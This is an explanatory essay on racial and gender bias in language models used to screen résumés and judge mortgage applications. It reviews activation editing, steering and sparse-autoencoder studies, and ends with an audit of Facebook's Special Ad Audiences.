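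Later work found that models sometimes do mention race or gender in their explanations. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on a larger set of the same researchers' résumés, paired with job descriptions. They counted an attribute as unmentioned if a model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where changing it flipped the decision. By that standard, they found unmentioned race and gender effects of about 3 to 5 points, again mostly in favour of Black and female applicants. In many other cases the models did mention race or gender, sometimes only to dismiss it as irrelevant. Explanations can therefore reveal that an attribute mattered, but an attribute's absence from them is poor evidence that it did not.

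### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks edit the model's activations rather than its prompt. They found the race and gender directions using artificial decision scenarios, published by Anthropic researchers in 2023, that vary a person's demographic details within the same scenario. They did not use the résumés to find the directions, so they could use them to test whether the edit also works on new material.

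The method, affine concept editing, has four steps, which the engineers carry out separately at each layer:

1. Run the model on inputs that signal one group and inputs that signal the other, and average the activations for each. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by that number's standard deviation σ, and scale the whole list to length 1. The result is the direction *u*.
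3. Find the two averages' positions along *u*, and take the midpoint: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation *v* to the midpoint along both the race and the gender direction.

The formula for the last step is:

v′ = v − (v·u_race − b_race) u_race − (v·u_gender − b_gender) u_gender

The term v·u is the activation's position along a direction, and the expression in brackets is its distance from the midpoint. Suppose activations average 7 along the race direction for inputs that suggest a white applicant and 3 for inputs that suggest a Black applicant, so the midpoint is 5. An activation at 6.5 moves down by 1.5 and one at 2 moves up by 3, so both end at 5. Their components at right angles to the direction don't change. The model makes this correction at every layer and for every token (a word or piece of a word).

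A simpler edit would set every position to 0. In this example, 0 is well outside the model's normal range, so later layers may not process it correctly. In early trials, Gemma-2 and Mistral still worked after this edit, but the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

Affine concept editing lacks LEACE's mathematical guarantee. Dividing by σ in the second step tilts *u* away from the line between the two averages, so the edit can leave a difference between them in other directions, which a linear classifier could still detect. The support for the method comes from how the edited models behave.

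### Results of the edit

It did well on that measure. The table gives Black applicants' lead over white applicants in percentage points, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. A negative number means white applicants were ahead.

| Model | Meta prompt, before | Meta prompt, after | General Motors and top 10%, before | General Motors and top 10%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 5.7 | 0.2 |
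| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 5.3 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 5.3 | 0.5 |

Across all their tests, including those for gender, Karvonen and Marks report that the gap remaining after editing was usually under 1% and always below 2.5%. These figures are averages over four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After editing, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 percentage points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another, but its average gap was less than 1 point. The 5.4-point gap is only 12 answers out of 222, so some of it may be chance. But an employer uses one prompt, and would need to test it on many more résumés.

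The edit also changed how many people got interviews, and the effect differed between models. With the Meta prompt, Mistral accepted about 34% of white applicants and 46% of Black applicants before the edit, and about 33% of each afterwards. Almost all of the reduction in the gap came from rejecting more Black applicants. Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of white applicants and 59% of Black applicants before the edit, and 67% of both afterwards.

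Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias. That doesn't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B, whose new rate is higher than either of the old ones. With the generic prompt, where there was little bias to correct, no model's overall acceptance rate moved by more than 1.8 points. An employer that edits a model would probably have to reset its pass mark. Whether such a correction is itself lawful depends on *Ricci v. DeStefano* and a 2026 Justice Department opinion.

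To see whether the edit damaged the models more generally, Karvonen and Marks tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. These losses are small compared with those from the nonlinear methods on the biographies. However, MMLU doesn't measure whether a model picks good employees, and the study had no data on applicants' job performance, which both sides in a disparate-impact case would need.

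The researchers acknowledge other gaps between their tests and real hiring. Most of their prompts had no detailed job description, which is central to real screening. They compared only Black applicants with white applicants and men with women, so the results don't cover age, disability, pregnancy or other ethnic groups.

### Paired tests and real applicant pools

All of these results come from paired tests. The Black and white applicants had the same 111 résumés, so the results show whether race or sex changes a decision, not whether real groups pass at equal rates.

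A hypothetical applicant pool shows how much the two can differ. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job, and 500 in group A and 300 in group B have a referral from a current employee. The model passes everyone with a referral. Among applicants without one, it passes no one in group A and 10% of group B, which is 70 out of 700.

| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Selection-rate ratio |
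|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 50% | 37% | 0.74 |
| After editing | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |

Before the edit, the model treats people differently because of their group. An applicant from group A without a referral has no chance of passing, but would have a 10% chance under a group B name. The edit removes this difference, so the model passes a paired test. But the 70 people from group B who had passed without a referral no longer do, and the ratio of group B's pass rate to group A's falls from 0.74 to 0.60. To reach 0.80, the employer would have to pass 400 people from group B, which is 30 more than passed before the edit and 100 more than pass after it.

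If the model had instead passed 10% of the group A applicants without a referral, the pass rates before editing would have been 55% for group A and 30% for group B, a ratio of 0.55. The same edit would then have raised the ratio to 0.60. The edited model has this ratio in both versions because it selects only on referrals, passing 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The employer would have to defend its use of referrals, much as Duke Power had to defend its diploma requirement.

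If the engineers had learned the direction from the applicants themselves, it would have reflected referrals as well as names, like the slanted arrow in the graph-paper example. Editing along it might then have narrowed the gap in pass rates, but the model could have failed the paired test.

Karvonen and Marks's scenarios change only the demographic details in the text, so the direction is much less likely to encode qualifications. This helps explain why the edit worked so well on paired résumés and did so little damage.

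Even a direction computed from paired names may partly encode qualifications, because a model can associate a name with competence. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for an "expertise" direction in three small open models by subtracting the average activation for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from the average for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years." Steering the models along this direction changed which candidates they accepted. Gemma-2 2B accepted 50% of a set of IT résumés without steering, 75% when steered towards expertise and 25% when steered away from it.

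Fuentes and Mueller built a second version of the direction from résumés that suited the job and résumés that didn't. They report that applicants' positions along these directions varied with race and gender, even though hiring rates didn't differ significantly between the groups. If the same happens in larger models, the difference between a model's representations of two names would partly reflect expertise. Giving every applicant the same position along that difference would then remove a stereotype, but also a little of the model's information about applicants' actual experience. Karvonen and Marks's tests wouldn't have detected this loss because their résumés had no measure of who was best qualified.

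### Which groups the models favour

Removing differential treatment can widen or narrow a disparity, depending on which group the model favoured in the first place. The largest study of this, Wang, Shen and Thaler's *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. Each model chose between two applicants 70,800 times. The applicants differed in qualifications, and their résumés stated their gender, race and whether they reported a disability. Wang and colleagues used a regression to separate the weight the models gave to each factor.

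Post-trained models, which developers have trained to follow instructions and human preferences, selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. They selected Black applicants 8% more often than white applicants, and applicants with a disability 6% less often than those without. In earlier experiments with human employers, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants.

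Most of the models' preference appears to come from post-training. Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with earlier versions trained only on raw text. The advantages for women and Black applicants were about five times as large after post-training, and the penalty for disability was about two and a half times as large. The original effects were small, so these multiples make the changes sound bigger than they are. Post-training also made qualifications affect the models' outputs much more, so an employer can't avoid the problem by going back to the earlier version.

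The averages leave out some variation between applicants. The models gave women, Black applicants and disabled applicants more credit than others for the same general skills, but penalised them more when the résumé had no work experience. A paired test that used only experienced applicants, as many would, could therefore overstate a group's advantage or miss a penalty on people new to the job market. Editing out race and gender has no obvious effect on the disability penalty, so engineers would need a separate direction and separate tests for disability.

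Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found a similar direction of bias using names alone. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of matching applicants for entry-level jobs. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.1 points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points a large experiment found among human recruiters at Fortune 500 companies. All the later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. The newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender.

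GPT-5.4-mini may still need editing despite that result. Gao and colleagues' prompt gave the company, job title and location but none of the culture text or selection targets that brought out the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests. A gap can also be zero because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Among the models released since 2024, even the one with the fewest changed decisions gave different answers to the two names in 547 pairs (2.3%). Some of these changes may come from the particular names rather than race. But Title VII protects individuals, and an applicant who lost an interview because of race is no better off if the model made the opposite mistake for someone else.

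A recruiter who makes the final decision may not correct these effects. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from racially biased simulated models. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the model's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### Weaker results with smaller models

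An earlier attempt to edit race out of hiring decisions was much less successful, and its models favoured different groups. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on short profiles of college and job applicants. Nguyen and Tan wrote the profiles and gave each applicant a name that suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or white. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with white names to college and 50% of those with Black names. LLaMA favoured Asian and Latino applicants for jobs.

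When Nguyen and Tan instructed Gemma not to discriminate by race, gender or religion in hiring, their measure of bias more than doubled. Stronger wording removed the gap between groups, but only because Gemma rejected everyone.

Nguyen and Tan looked for a whole set of directions that carried race, where Karvonen and Marks used a single one. They trained the set with a swapping test:

1. Take two applicants with different names and qualifications.
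2. Replace the part of the first applicant's activation that lies in the candidate set with the same part of the second's.
3. Check whether the model now decides as it would if the first applicant had the second's name.
4. Adjust the set until the two decisions agree as often as possible.

With 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the decisions agreed up to 85% of the time. To remove bias, Nguyen and Tan then replaced each applicant's values in those dimensions with the average over all applicants. This resembles moving everyone to a midpoint, but they did it at one layer and only at the last token of the prompt.

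The bias score measures how much individual decisions change with the applicant's name, so changes in opposite directions can't cancel out. Each set of qualifications gets four decisions, one for each group of names. The score is the standard deviation of those four decisions, multiplied by 100 and averaged over all sets of qualifications. It is 0 if names never affect the decision and 50 if the decisions always split two against two.

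For Gemma, averaging reduced the score from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions (57%) and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring (38%). Hiring rates for the four groups then ranged from 66% to 67.5%, so the gap had nearly disappeared by Karvonen and Marks's measure. However, the score of 5.3 indicates that names still changed some decisions. For LLaMA, the edit reduced the score by 32% in admissions but failed in hiring.

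The edit also transferred poorly to new prompts, although race dimensions that Nguyen and Tan had found in admissions reduced Gemma's bias in hiring from 7.3 to 2.7. When they presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit cut the overall admission rate from about 41% to 4%. It did no better than a crude baseline when the profile explicitly stated the applicant's race.

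Karvonen and Marks knew of this failure and used artificial scenarios to find their directions, partly to see whether they could avoid it. Their edit transferred well to résumés and company prompts. Their models were several times larger, they edited every layer and token, and they removed far fewer dimensions. No experiment has yet shown which of these differences explains the better transfer. An employer therefore can't assume that an edit that worked on one model will work on another, or that it will keep working if the layout of the application form changes.

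### Signals that remain without a name

Some employers delete names and other identifying details before the model sees a résumé. Karvonen and Marks tested whether this was enough to prevent bias by removing the names and adding one line that described the applicant as an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or in the same two cities with mostly white students (Georgetown or Emory). With the Meta prompt, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points.

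The edit reduced these gaps, even though its race direction came from data about people, not colleges. Mistral had favoured the historically Black colleges, but after the edit it favoured Georgetown and Emory by one point. Gemma-3 12B overshot further, favouring Georgetown and Emory by 2.1 points on average and by 4.5 points under one of the instructions. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the four colleges also differ in prestige and in other ways. But an edit aimed at race would be unlikely to close a gap caused by prestige, and they regard this result as their strongest evidence that the models were inferring race.

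Ordinary details of a person's life can have the same effect as a college. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. One version might list Mandarin and building computers, another Tamil and classical Indian dance.

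The models that Tan and colleagues tested could usually identify an applicant's ethnicity and gender from details such as languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Languages revealed ethnicity almost completely. When the researchers removed them along with the other details, one model's score for recognising ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect. Activities, volunteering and hobbies each improved the model's guesses about gender, so deleting any one of them would have left much of that information in place.

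All 18 models in the study also made hiring decisions. In one test, they compared each version with the original résumé, which lacked the extra details. Versions that suggested the applicant was a Chinese man did best on average, and Chinese and Caucasian applicants generally ranked above Malay and Indian applicants. The win rates of the best and worst groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average, and by slightly more when the models had to explain their choices. The direction of bias in American tests with Black and white names is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat other groups in other countries.

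Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details and used résumés written by a language model, so the gaps show how sensitive the models are to those details rather than how much discrimination there is in Singapore. They also didn't test any edits to the models. A direction learned from Black and white American names might not remove the effect of listing Tamil or a Malay drum ensemble on a résumé, and each new group would need its own direction and paired tests.

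These tests are also harder to interpret than tests with names. A name has no bearing on the work, so any change in the decision is suspect, but a robotics club might reasonably count in favour of an engineer, as Tan and colleagues note. They excluded jobs that required a particular language, and when language was the only difference between two résumés, all four models they tested still selected the Chinese-associated version most often. But many jobs in Singapore involve customers who speak Malay or Tamil, and for those jobs an edit that hid an applicant's languages from the model would also hide a qualification.

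## Hidden race signals in models that judge mortgage applications

Karvonen and Marks edited models to correct their unequal treatment of different names. Other models already give the same answer whatever the name, but their activations still differ by race. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied such models in mortgage lending in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. Both work at the Bank of England, but their paper is a preliminary draft and doesn't represent the Bank's views.

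The experiment used 1,500 pairs of generated applications. Each application included a credit score, an income, a loan amount, a US county and a loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a share of the home's value. The two applications in a pair differed only in the applicant's name, drawn from 15 names common among Black Americans or 15 common among white Americans. Gemma-3 12B acted as the underwriter and had to answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny.

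The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It gave the two copies different answers in only 22 pairs, approving just the white-named copy in 12 and just the Black-named copy in 10. A gap this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). The approval rate rose with the credit score, so the model was using information in the applications.

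When Karvonen and Marks tested Gemma-3 12B on résumés, it favoured Black applicants by 10 percentage points once the prompt included realistic company details. The mortgage prompt was only a few lines long, so the equal approval rates may not hold for a lender that adds its own policies and instructions.

### The race signal inside the model

Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. For each pair, they subtracted the white-named copy's activation from the Black-named copy's and averaged the results over all pairs. This average difference, μ, is a race direction, and its length measures how far apart the two groups' averages are.

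The length of μ was close to zero at the first layer, rose to about 1,200 at the second-to-last layer, and fell to about 8 at the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as the model amplifying information about race, then suppressing it just before answering.

The race signal grew in absolute terms but hardly grew relative to the activations, which also got larger. The difference was about 1% of the size of a typical activation both at layer 24, where it starts to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks.

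### Steering approvals into denials

A difference in activations may not affect the model's answer. Researchers use *steering* to test whether it can. They push activations along a direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this as a causal test of what a feature represents.

Tripathy and Buckmann replaced each activation *h* at a chosen layer with:

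h + d · α · μ

Here *d* is +1 to push towards the Black average and −1 to push towards the white average. The strength α went up to 40, where a strength of 1 would add the average difference that changing the name makes.

The researchers steered the model on a random sample of 100 pairs of applications. Before steering, it had approved 32 of the white-named applications and 31 of the Black-named ones. When they shifted its activations for the 32 approved white-named applications towards the average for Black-named applications, at a strength of 40 in layers 18 to 24, nearly all became denials. The reverse shift changed far fewer decisions on approved Black-named applications. Steering turned few denials into approvals for either group.

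Qwen2.5 14B also approved the two groups at similar rates, and the difference between the groups in its activations also grew through the layers. But steering had the opposite asymmetry. It changed the most decisions when Tripathy and Buckmann pushed Black-named applications towards the white average, and it worked best in later layers. These directions are therefore hard to interpret as a hidden prejudice against Black borrowers that the models share.

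The asymmetry is also probably between the two directions of the push rather than the two groups of applicants, so it may be weak evidence of how a model treats those groups. Two copies of an application start only one μ apart on average, far less than a push of 40μ. Gemma's approved Black-named applications would probably have become denials too if Tripathy and Buckmann had pushed them further in the Black direction, but none of their four tests did this.

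A third model, Llama-3.1 8B, gave no reliable result. At the layers where steering had an effect, the model assigned less than half of its probability to "A" and "B" combined, so its output was no longer a proper answer to the question.

### How much steering proves

The main problem with these results is the size of the steering vector. At a strength of 40, it is about 40% as large as the activation it is added to. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that steering this heavily can move activations outside the range later layers were trained on, which can make the output incoherent. The paired test already gives a good idea of the effect of a shift of natural size, because changing the name moves the activation by μ on average. Changing the name changed the decision in 22 of 1,500 pairs.

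Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied the effect of a steering vector's size. They steered a Qwen model to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen's activations and 26 times as long in Llama's. When shortened to the natural size, the vectors had little effect. A large steering vector can therefore produce an answer without recreating the activation that normally leads to it.

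Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained a model to track a changing state, edited its internal record of that state, and checked its next step. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time. Changing the move also changed the result, so the model was computing from the edited value. Tripathy and Buckmann have no comparable evidence that Gemma computes creditworthiness from race.

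*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing a steering direction as a "control handle" that may not be a variable the model uses. For example, in Fuentes and Mueller's hiring experiment, steering Llama-3 8B away from "expertise" cut its hiring rate from 95% to 41%. But without steering, the candidates it rejected often scored higher on expertise than those it accepted, so the direction could be used to change the model's decisions even though it didn't explain the ones made without steering.

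Tripathy and Buckmann ran two further tests. The first addressed a puzzle in Gemma, where the race difference was largest in the late layers but steering there changed few decisions. To check whether the late signal was noise, they took μ from layers 40 to 46 and added it at layer 24. With the vector from layer 46, a strength of 10 was enough to turn all 32 approvals into denials. They conclude that the late signal is still relevant to the decision. However, μ is much longer at layer 46 than at layer 24, and they did not rescale it, so the stronger effect may come from its greater length.

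The second test was a placebo, in which both names in a pair came from the same racial group. The average difference was much smaller, and steering with it changed far fewer decisions. These results are good evidence that the signal reflects race and not just a difference between names. They are weaker evidence that the race direction has a special effect on approvals, because steering with a shorter vector changes the model's activations less, whatever its direction.

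A better control would push activations equally far in unrelated directions. When Shih and colleagues did this, Llama responded mainly to the intended direction, but Qwen also responded to several others. Because the mortgage experiment lacked this control, I think it shows that the race signal can change decisions under a large push, but not that it is close to changing them in ordinary use.

### Searching for a race feature

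Tripathy and Buckmann also used *sparse autoencoders* to try to find out what the race signal consists of. A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands. Researchers use these features to interpret what a model represents, because many of them respond to something recognisable, such as legal language or a particular city.

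Researchers searched four layers of Gemma-3 for features whose activity differed between Black-named and white-named applications, after accounting for financial details and county. None of the top features had a recognisable connection to race, so the search did not find a "race feature" that an engineer could switch off. Information about race may be spread over many features, or the list of about 16,000 features may have been too short to include one for race.

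Switching off features that track race can also backfire. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked Gemma-2 9B to match names and professions with races and genders, and professions with levels of education. Matching names with races tests recognition, and matching professions with races tests stereotyping. They then switched off 100 features per layer, chosen either by how much each feature affected the model's answer or by how closely it correlated with a demographic label.

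The table shows how the errors changed. For race and gender, the error is the distance from an even split between groups within each profession. For education, it is the distance from the actual US figures.

| Features removed | Chosen by | Race error | Gender error | Education error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, from names | Effect on answer | −34% | – | – |
| Race, from names | Correlation | +24% | – | – |
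| Race, from professions | Effect on answer | −23% | – | +19% |
| Gender, from professions | Effect on answer | – | −3.5% | +34% |
| Education, from professions | Effect on answer | −10% | −10% | +75% |
| Education, from professions | Correlation | +3% | −4% | −31% |

Removing the features that best tracked race made racial stereotyping worse. Removing the features with the most effect on the model's answer reduced stereotyping by about a third. After that removal, the model could still match 93% of names with the right race, down from 95%. Many of the features with the most effect responded to formal or technical language, not to mentions of race.

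Even the successful edits had side effects. Removing race or gender features made the model less accurate about education, and removing education features chosen by their effect led it to assign a bachelor's degree to almost every teacher. The average result for race also hid differences between occupations, with stereotyping falling for engineers and developers but rising for janitors and carpenters.

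These were word-matching tasks, so the percentages don't predict what would happen to real applicants. But education is a qualification for many jobs, and an edit that distorts how a hiring model represents it could make the model less accurate or create a new disparity. Engineers who remove one protected attribute therefore need to retest the others and the qualifications the model is supposed to assess.

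### What erasure would change for borrowers

Removing the race signal would change almost nothing in Tripathy and Buckmann's paired test. A perfect edit would make the model give both copies of an application the same answer. That would correct the 22 inconsistent pairs (1.5%) and eliminate the gap in approval rates, which is only 0.13 percentage points.

The edit might still be useful as a precaution. Tripathy and Buckmann found that hostile prompts and a little fine-tuning could make the model discriminate against applicants with Black names. Removing the signal might make this harder, but they didn't test any form of erasure. Someone who can retrain a model can probably undo the edit too. It is also unclear which direction engineers should remove. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many different vectors can have the same effect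 on a model's behaviour, so a vector that steers well may not be the one the model uses.

Editing is more useful when a model does treat borrowers differently by race. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) asked five open models from 2024 to set interest rates for 197 simulated mortgage applicants. When the prompt included the applicant's finances and race, the models charged Black applicants an average of 5 to 32 basis points (0.05 to 0.32 percentage points) more than otherwise identical white applicants. Replacing race with a college, either Howard or Brigham Young University, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

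Cook and Kazinnik found a race direction from pairs of sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white", then steered the models along it. Across all their tests, this reduced the average difference in rates by about a third, but did not eliminate it in any model. The reduction was larger for Mistral when the prompt stated race and included full finances. The average difference fell from 14 basis points to 3.9, and the number of applicants whose rate depended on race fell from 52 to 19.

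They steered only one group's applications, choosing the group and steering strength that brought the rates closest together. A lender that used this method would need to know each applicant's race and process the application differently because of it, which looks like disparate treatment. Affine concept editing avoids this problem by applying the same rule to everyone.

Simply telling a model to make unbiased decisions may also work for some models. Bowen, Price and colleagues found in *Understanding LLM behavior in regulated financial tasks* that language models set interest rates 35 basis points higher on average for Black applicants, about the same increase as for a 30-point drop in credit score. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the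 gap in approvals and significantly reduced the gap in rates. Such instructions were unreliable in the résumé experiments, so a lender would need to check that they work with its own prompt.

These edits and instructions do not remove financial differences between borrowers. Tripathy and Buckmann gave both copies of each application the same credit score, income and loan-to-value ratio, so their groups were identical by design, unlike real groups of borrowers. In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) report that Black Americans are substantially more likely than white Americans both to have a mortgage application rejected and to default. Whether the market counts as fair depends on which of six definitions of fairness they use.

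Like the hypothetical résumé screener, a model that relies on these financial details can still approve groups at different rates after its race signal is removed. Whether the lender has to justify that gap depends on federal and state lending law. Federal regulators narrowed their rules in 2026, but some states did not.

Financial details can also carry past discrimination into new decisions. The model in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) was trained on real mortgage decisions with added artificial bias against Hispanic and Latino applicants. It used only standard underwriting variables, without applicants' ethnicity, but still reproduced some of the bias. Erasing the ethnicity signal from applicants' names would not have helped, because the model was not given names.

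### Auditing decisions or activations

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that testing a model's outputs is not enough to show that it is safe for lending. They suggest that regulators could also require vendors to inject race, gender and age directions into a model and show that its decisions don't systematically change. They have in mind British principles for AI in finance and the EU's AI Act, which emphasise detecting and preventing possible bias.

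Fuentes and Mueller draw a similar conclusion from career advice. They gave three models questions from 20 occupations and added a phrase about the user, such as "I'm a woman". The models' internal expertise scores varied with race and gender. The reading level of their answers hardly varied with either, but it did vary with income. Adding the user's occupation generally reduced the differences in expertise scores.

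The hiring decisions are weaker evidence of a hidden difference than the career questions are. The appendix reports no significant difference between groups in the internal signals, which contradicts the main text. In Gemma-2 9B, for example, the four groups' average expertise scores ranged only from 67.0 to 67.3.

US discrimination law concerns what happens to applicants. A loan officer who notices an applicant's race, and even associates it with risk, has not denied the loan because of race if the officer would have denied the same application from someone of another race. Likewise, changing the name did not change the model's decision in 1,478 of Tripathy and Buckmann's 1,500 pairs, so the race signal alone would give those applicants little basis for a disparate-treatment claim. The signal could help explain a difference in decisions, but those pairs showed none. A disparate-impact claim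 does not require a race signal.

The injection test would be difficult to use as a legal standard for another reason. At the natural size, it mostly repeats the paired test, but at 40 times that size, a model could fail on an activation that no real application would produce. Regulators would have to choose a strength between the two, and the experiments so far give them no principled way to do so.

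But Tripathy and Buckmann are right that passing one output test is limited evidence, since Gemma-3 12B treated names equally in one test but not in realistic hiring prompts. A lender can check for this problem by running paired tests on the exact prompt it plans to use and repeating them whenever the prompt or the model changes. These tests don't require examining the model's internals.

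## Facebook's advertising audiences built without protected attributes

Erasure is meant to remove what a model has inferred about an applicant's race or sex. Companies have long had the simpler option of leaving protected attributes out of the data. As part of a legal settlement, Facebook did this in 2019 for housing, job and credit advertisements, and outside researchers then measured how much the audiences changed.

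### Lookalike Audiences and the 2019 settlement

An advertiser can give Facebook the email addresses or phone numbers of its customers or staff. Facebook matches these to its users, who become the *source audience*. A tool called Lookalike Audiences let the advertiser reach more people like them. The advertiser chose a country and a size, from 1% to 10% of the country's population, and Facebook's algorithm picked that many people who shared "common qualities" with the source audience.

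In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents exclude members of protected groups from seeing housing ads. They settled a year later. For housing, job and credit ads, Lookalike Audiences could no longer use a user's age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, ZIP code or "interested in" profile field. It could still use country, region, profession and field of study. Facebook named the new version Special Ad Audiences and said it relied on similarities in online behaviour and activity.

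The settlement also limited ordinary targeting. Facebook removed targeting options whose names described protected groups or seemed to be associated with them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's later *Settlement Agreement* (2022), which kept these limits in place. Advertisers could no longer choose an age range or a gender, and had to target at least a 15-mile radius around any location, according to AvenueHQ's *Facebook Advertising Changes for US Clients*.

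Special Ad Audiences would automatically have passed a paired test that changed only the gender field on someone's profile. The algorithm did not read that field, so the change could not affect whether the tool picked that person.

### The audit

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether Special Ad audiences were less skewed than the older Lookalike audiences. They built source audiences from public voter records, which give each voter's gender and age and, in North Carolina, race. One source audience might consist of 10,000 women from New York. From each source audience they created one audience of each type, at the smallest size, 1% of the US population.

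To measure gender and age, they showed both audiences the same bland ad for Google's search engine and used the breakdown of people reached that Facebook gives every advertiser. The table shows the share of those people who belonged to the same group as the source audience.

| Source audience | Lookalike | Special Ad |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| All men | over 99% | over 95% |
| All aged 18–24 | 88.7% | 88.3% |
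| All aged 35–44 | 54.8% | 36.1% |
| All aged 65 and over | 66.4% | 48.5% |

Removing gender from the inputs had little effect on the gender makeup of the audiences. Sapiezynski and colleagues describe the age results as almost equally biased too, but that description fits the youngest group better than the older ones. For a source audience aged 65 and over, the share of people reached who were in that age group fell by 18 points. Nearly half were still 65 or over, even though the tool had no access to anyone's age.

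Race was harder to measure, because Facebook doesn't report it to advertisers. The researchers instead made new, much larger lists of 900,000 white voters and 900,000 Black voters, and used Facebook's estimates of how many people an ad could reach to work out how many people on each list the tool had picked. In one example, Facebook could reach 81,000 people on the white list and 397,000 people in North Carolina from a Lookalike audience. Excluding the white list from that audience reduced its reach to 360,000, so the tool had picked 37,000 of the reachable white voters, or about 46%.

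They measured political views the same way, using party registration. In the table, "same group" is the share of reachable voters from the source audience's own group whom the tool picked. The ratio is that share divided by the share for the other group.

| Source audience | Tool | Same group | Other group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% | 3.8 |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% | 5.1 |
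| White voters | Lookalike | 42.0% | 16.9% | 2.5 |
| White voters | Special Ad | 35.8% | 10.4% | 3.4 |
| Democrats | Lookalike | 51.6% | 31.8% | 1.6 |
| Democrats | Special Ad | 42.2% | 25.8% | 1.6 |
| Republicans | Lookalike | 50.0% | 28.1% | 1.8 |
| Republicans | Special Ad | 47.0% | 25.0% | 1.9 |

The racial skew, measured by the ratio, was larger with the new tool. That may be an accident of these lists, since the researchers repeated the race test with 20 source audiences for each race and found a slightly smaller skew in Special Ad audiences. The race and party figures are also weaker evidence than those for gender and age, because most people in the audiences did not appear in the voter records and their race is unknown. Sapiezynski and colleagues call these results suggestive but not conclusive.

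A source audience of 10,000 women is an artificial test, because no ordinary employer would upload one. So the researchers also acted as an employer, in this case Facebook, looking for people like its existing staff. They generated about 12 million possible email addresses ending in "@fb.com", and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. The researchers built a Special Ad audience from these matches and a comparison audience from random American phone numbers.

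When a generic job ad was shown to the audience based on Facebook's staff, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for the random audience. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the people reached in the staff-based audience and 15% in the random one. An employer could have used this tool believing that it prevented discrimination and still have shown its job ads mostly to men, many of them young.

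Sapiezynski and colleagues thought the skew was to be expected in a complex system whose remaining inputs correlate with the removed ones. They did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or building the tool badly.

### How the remaining features rebuilt the skew

The researchers tested the tool from outside, so they could not identify the features responsible. But many weak clues would be enough. Suppose an algorithm has yes-or-no facts about each user, such as whether the person follows a certain page, and each fact is true of 60% of women and 40% of men. One fact identifies a user's gender only 60% of the time. If the facts are otherwise unrelated, guessing by the majority of 25 facts is right about 85% of the time, and by the majority of 101 about 98%. Real clues overlap, so an algorithm would need more of them, but a social network has many to draw on.

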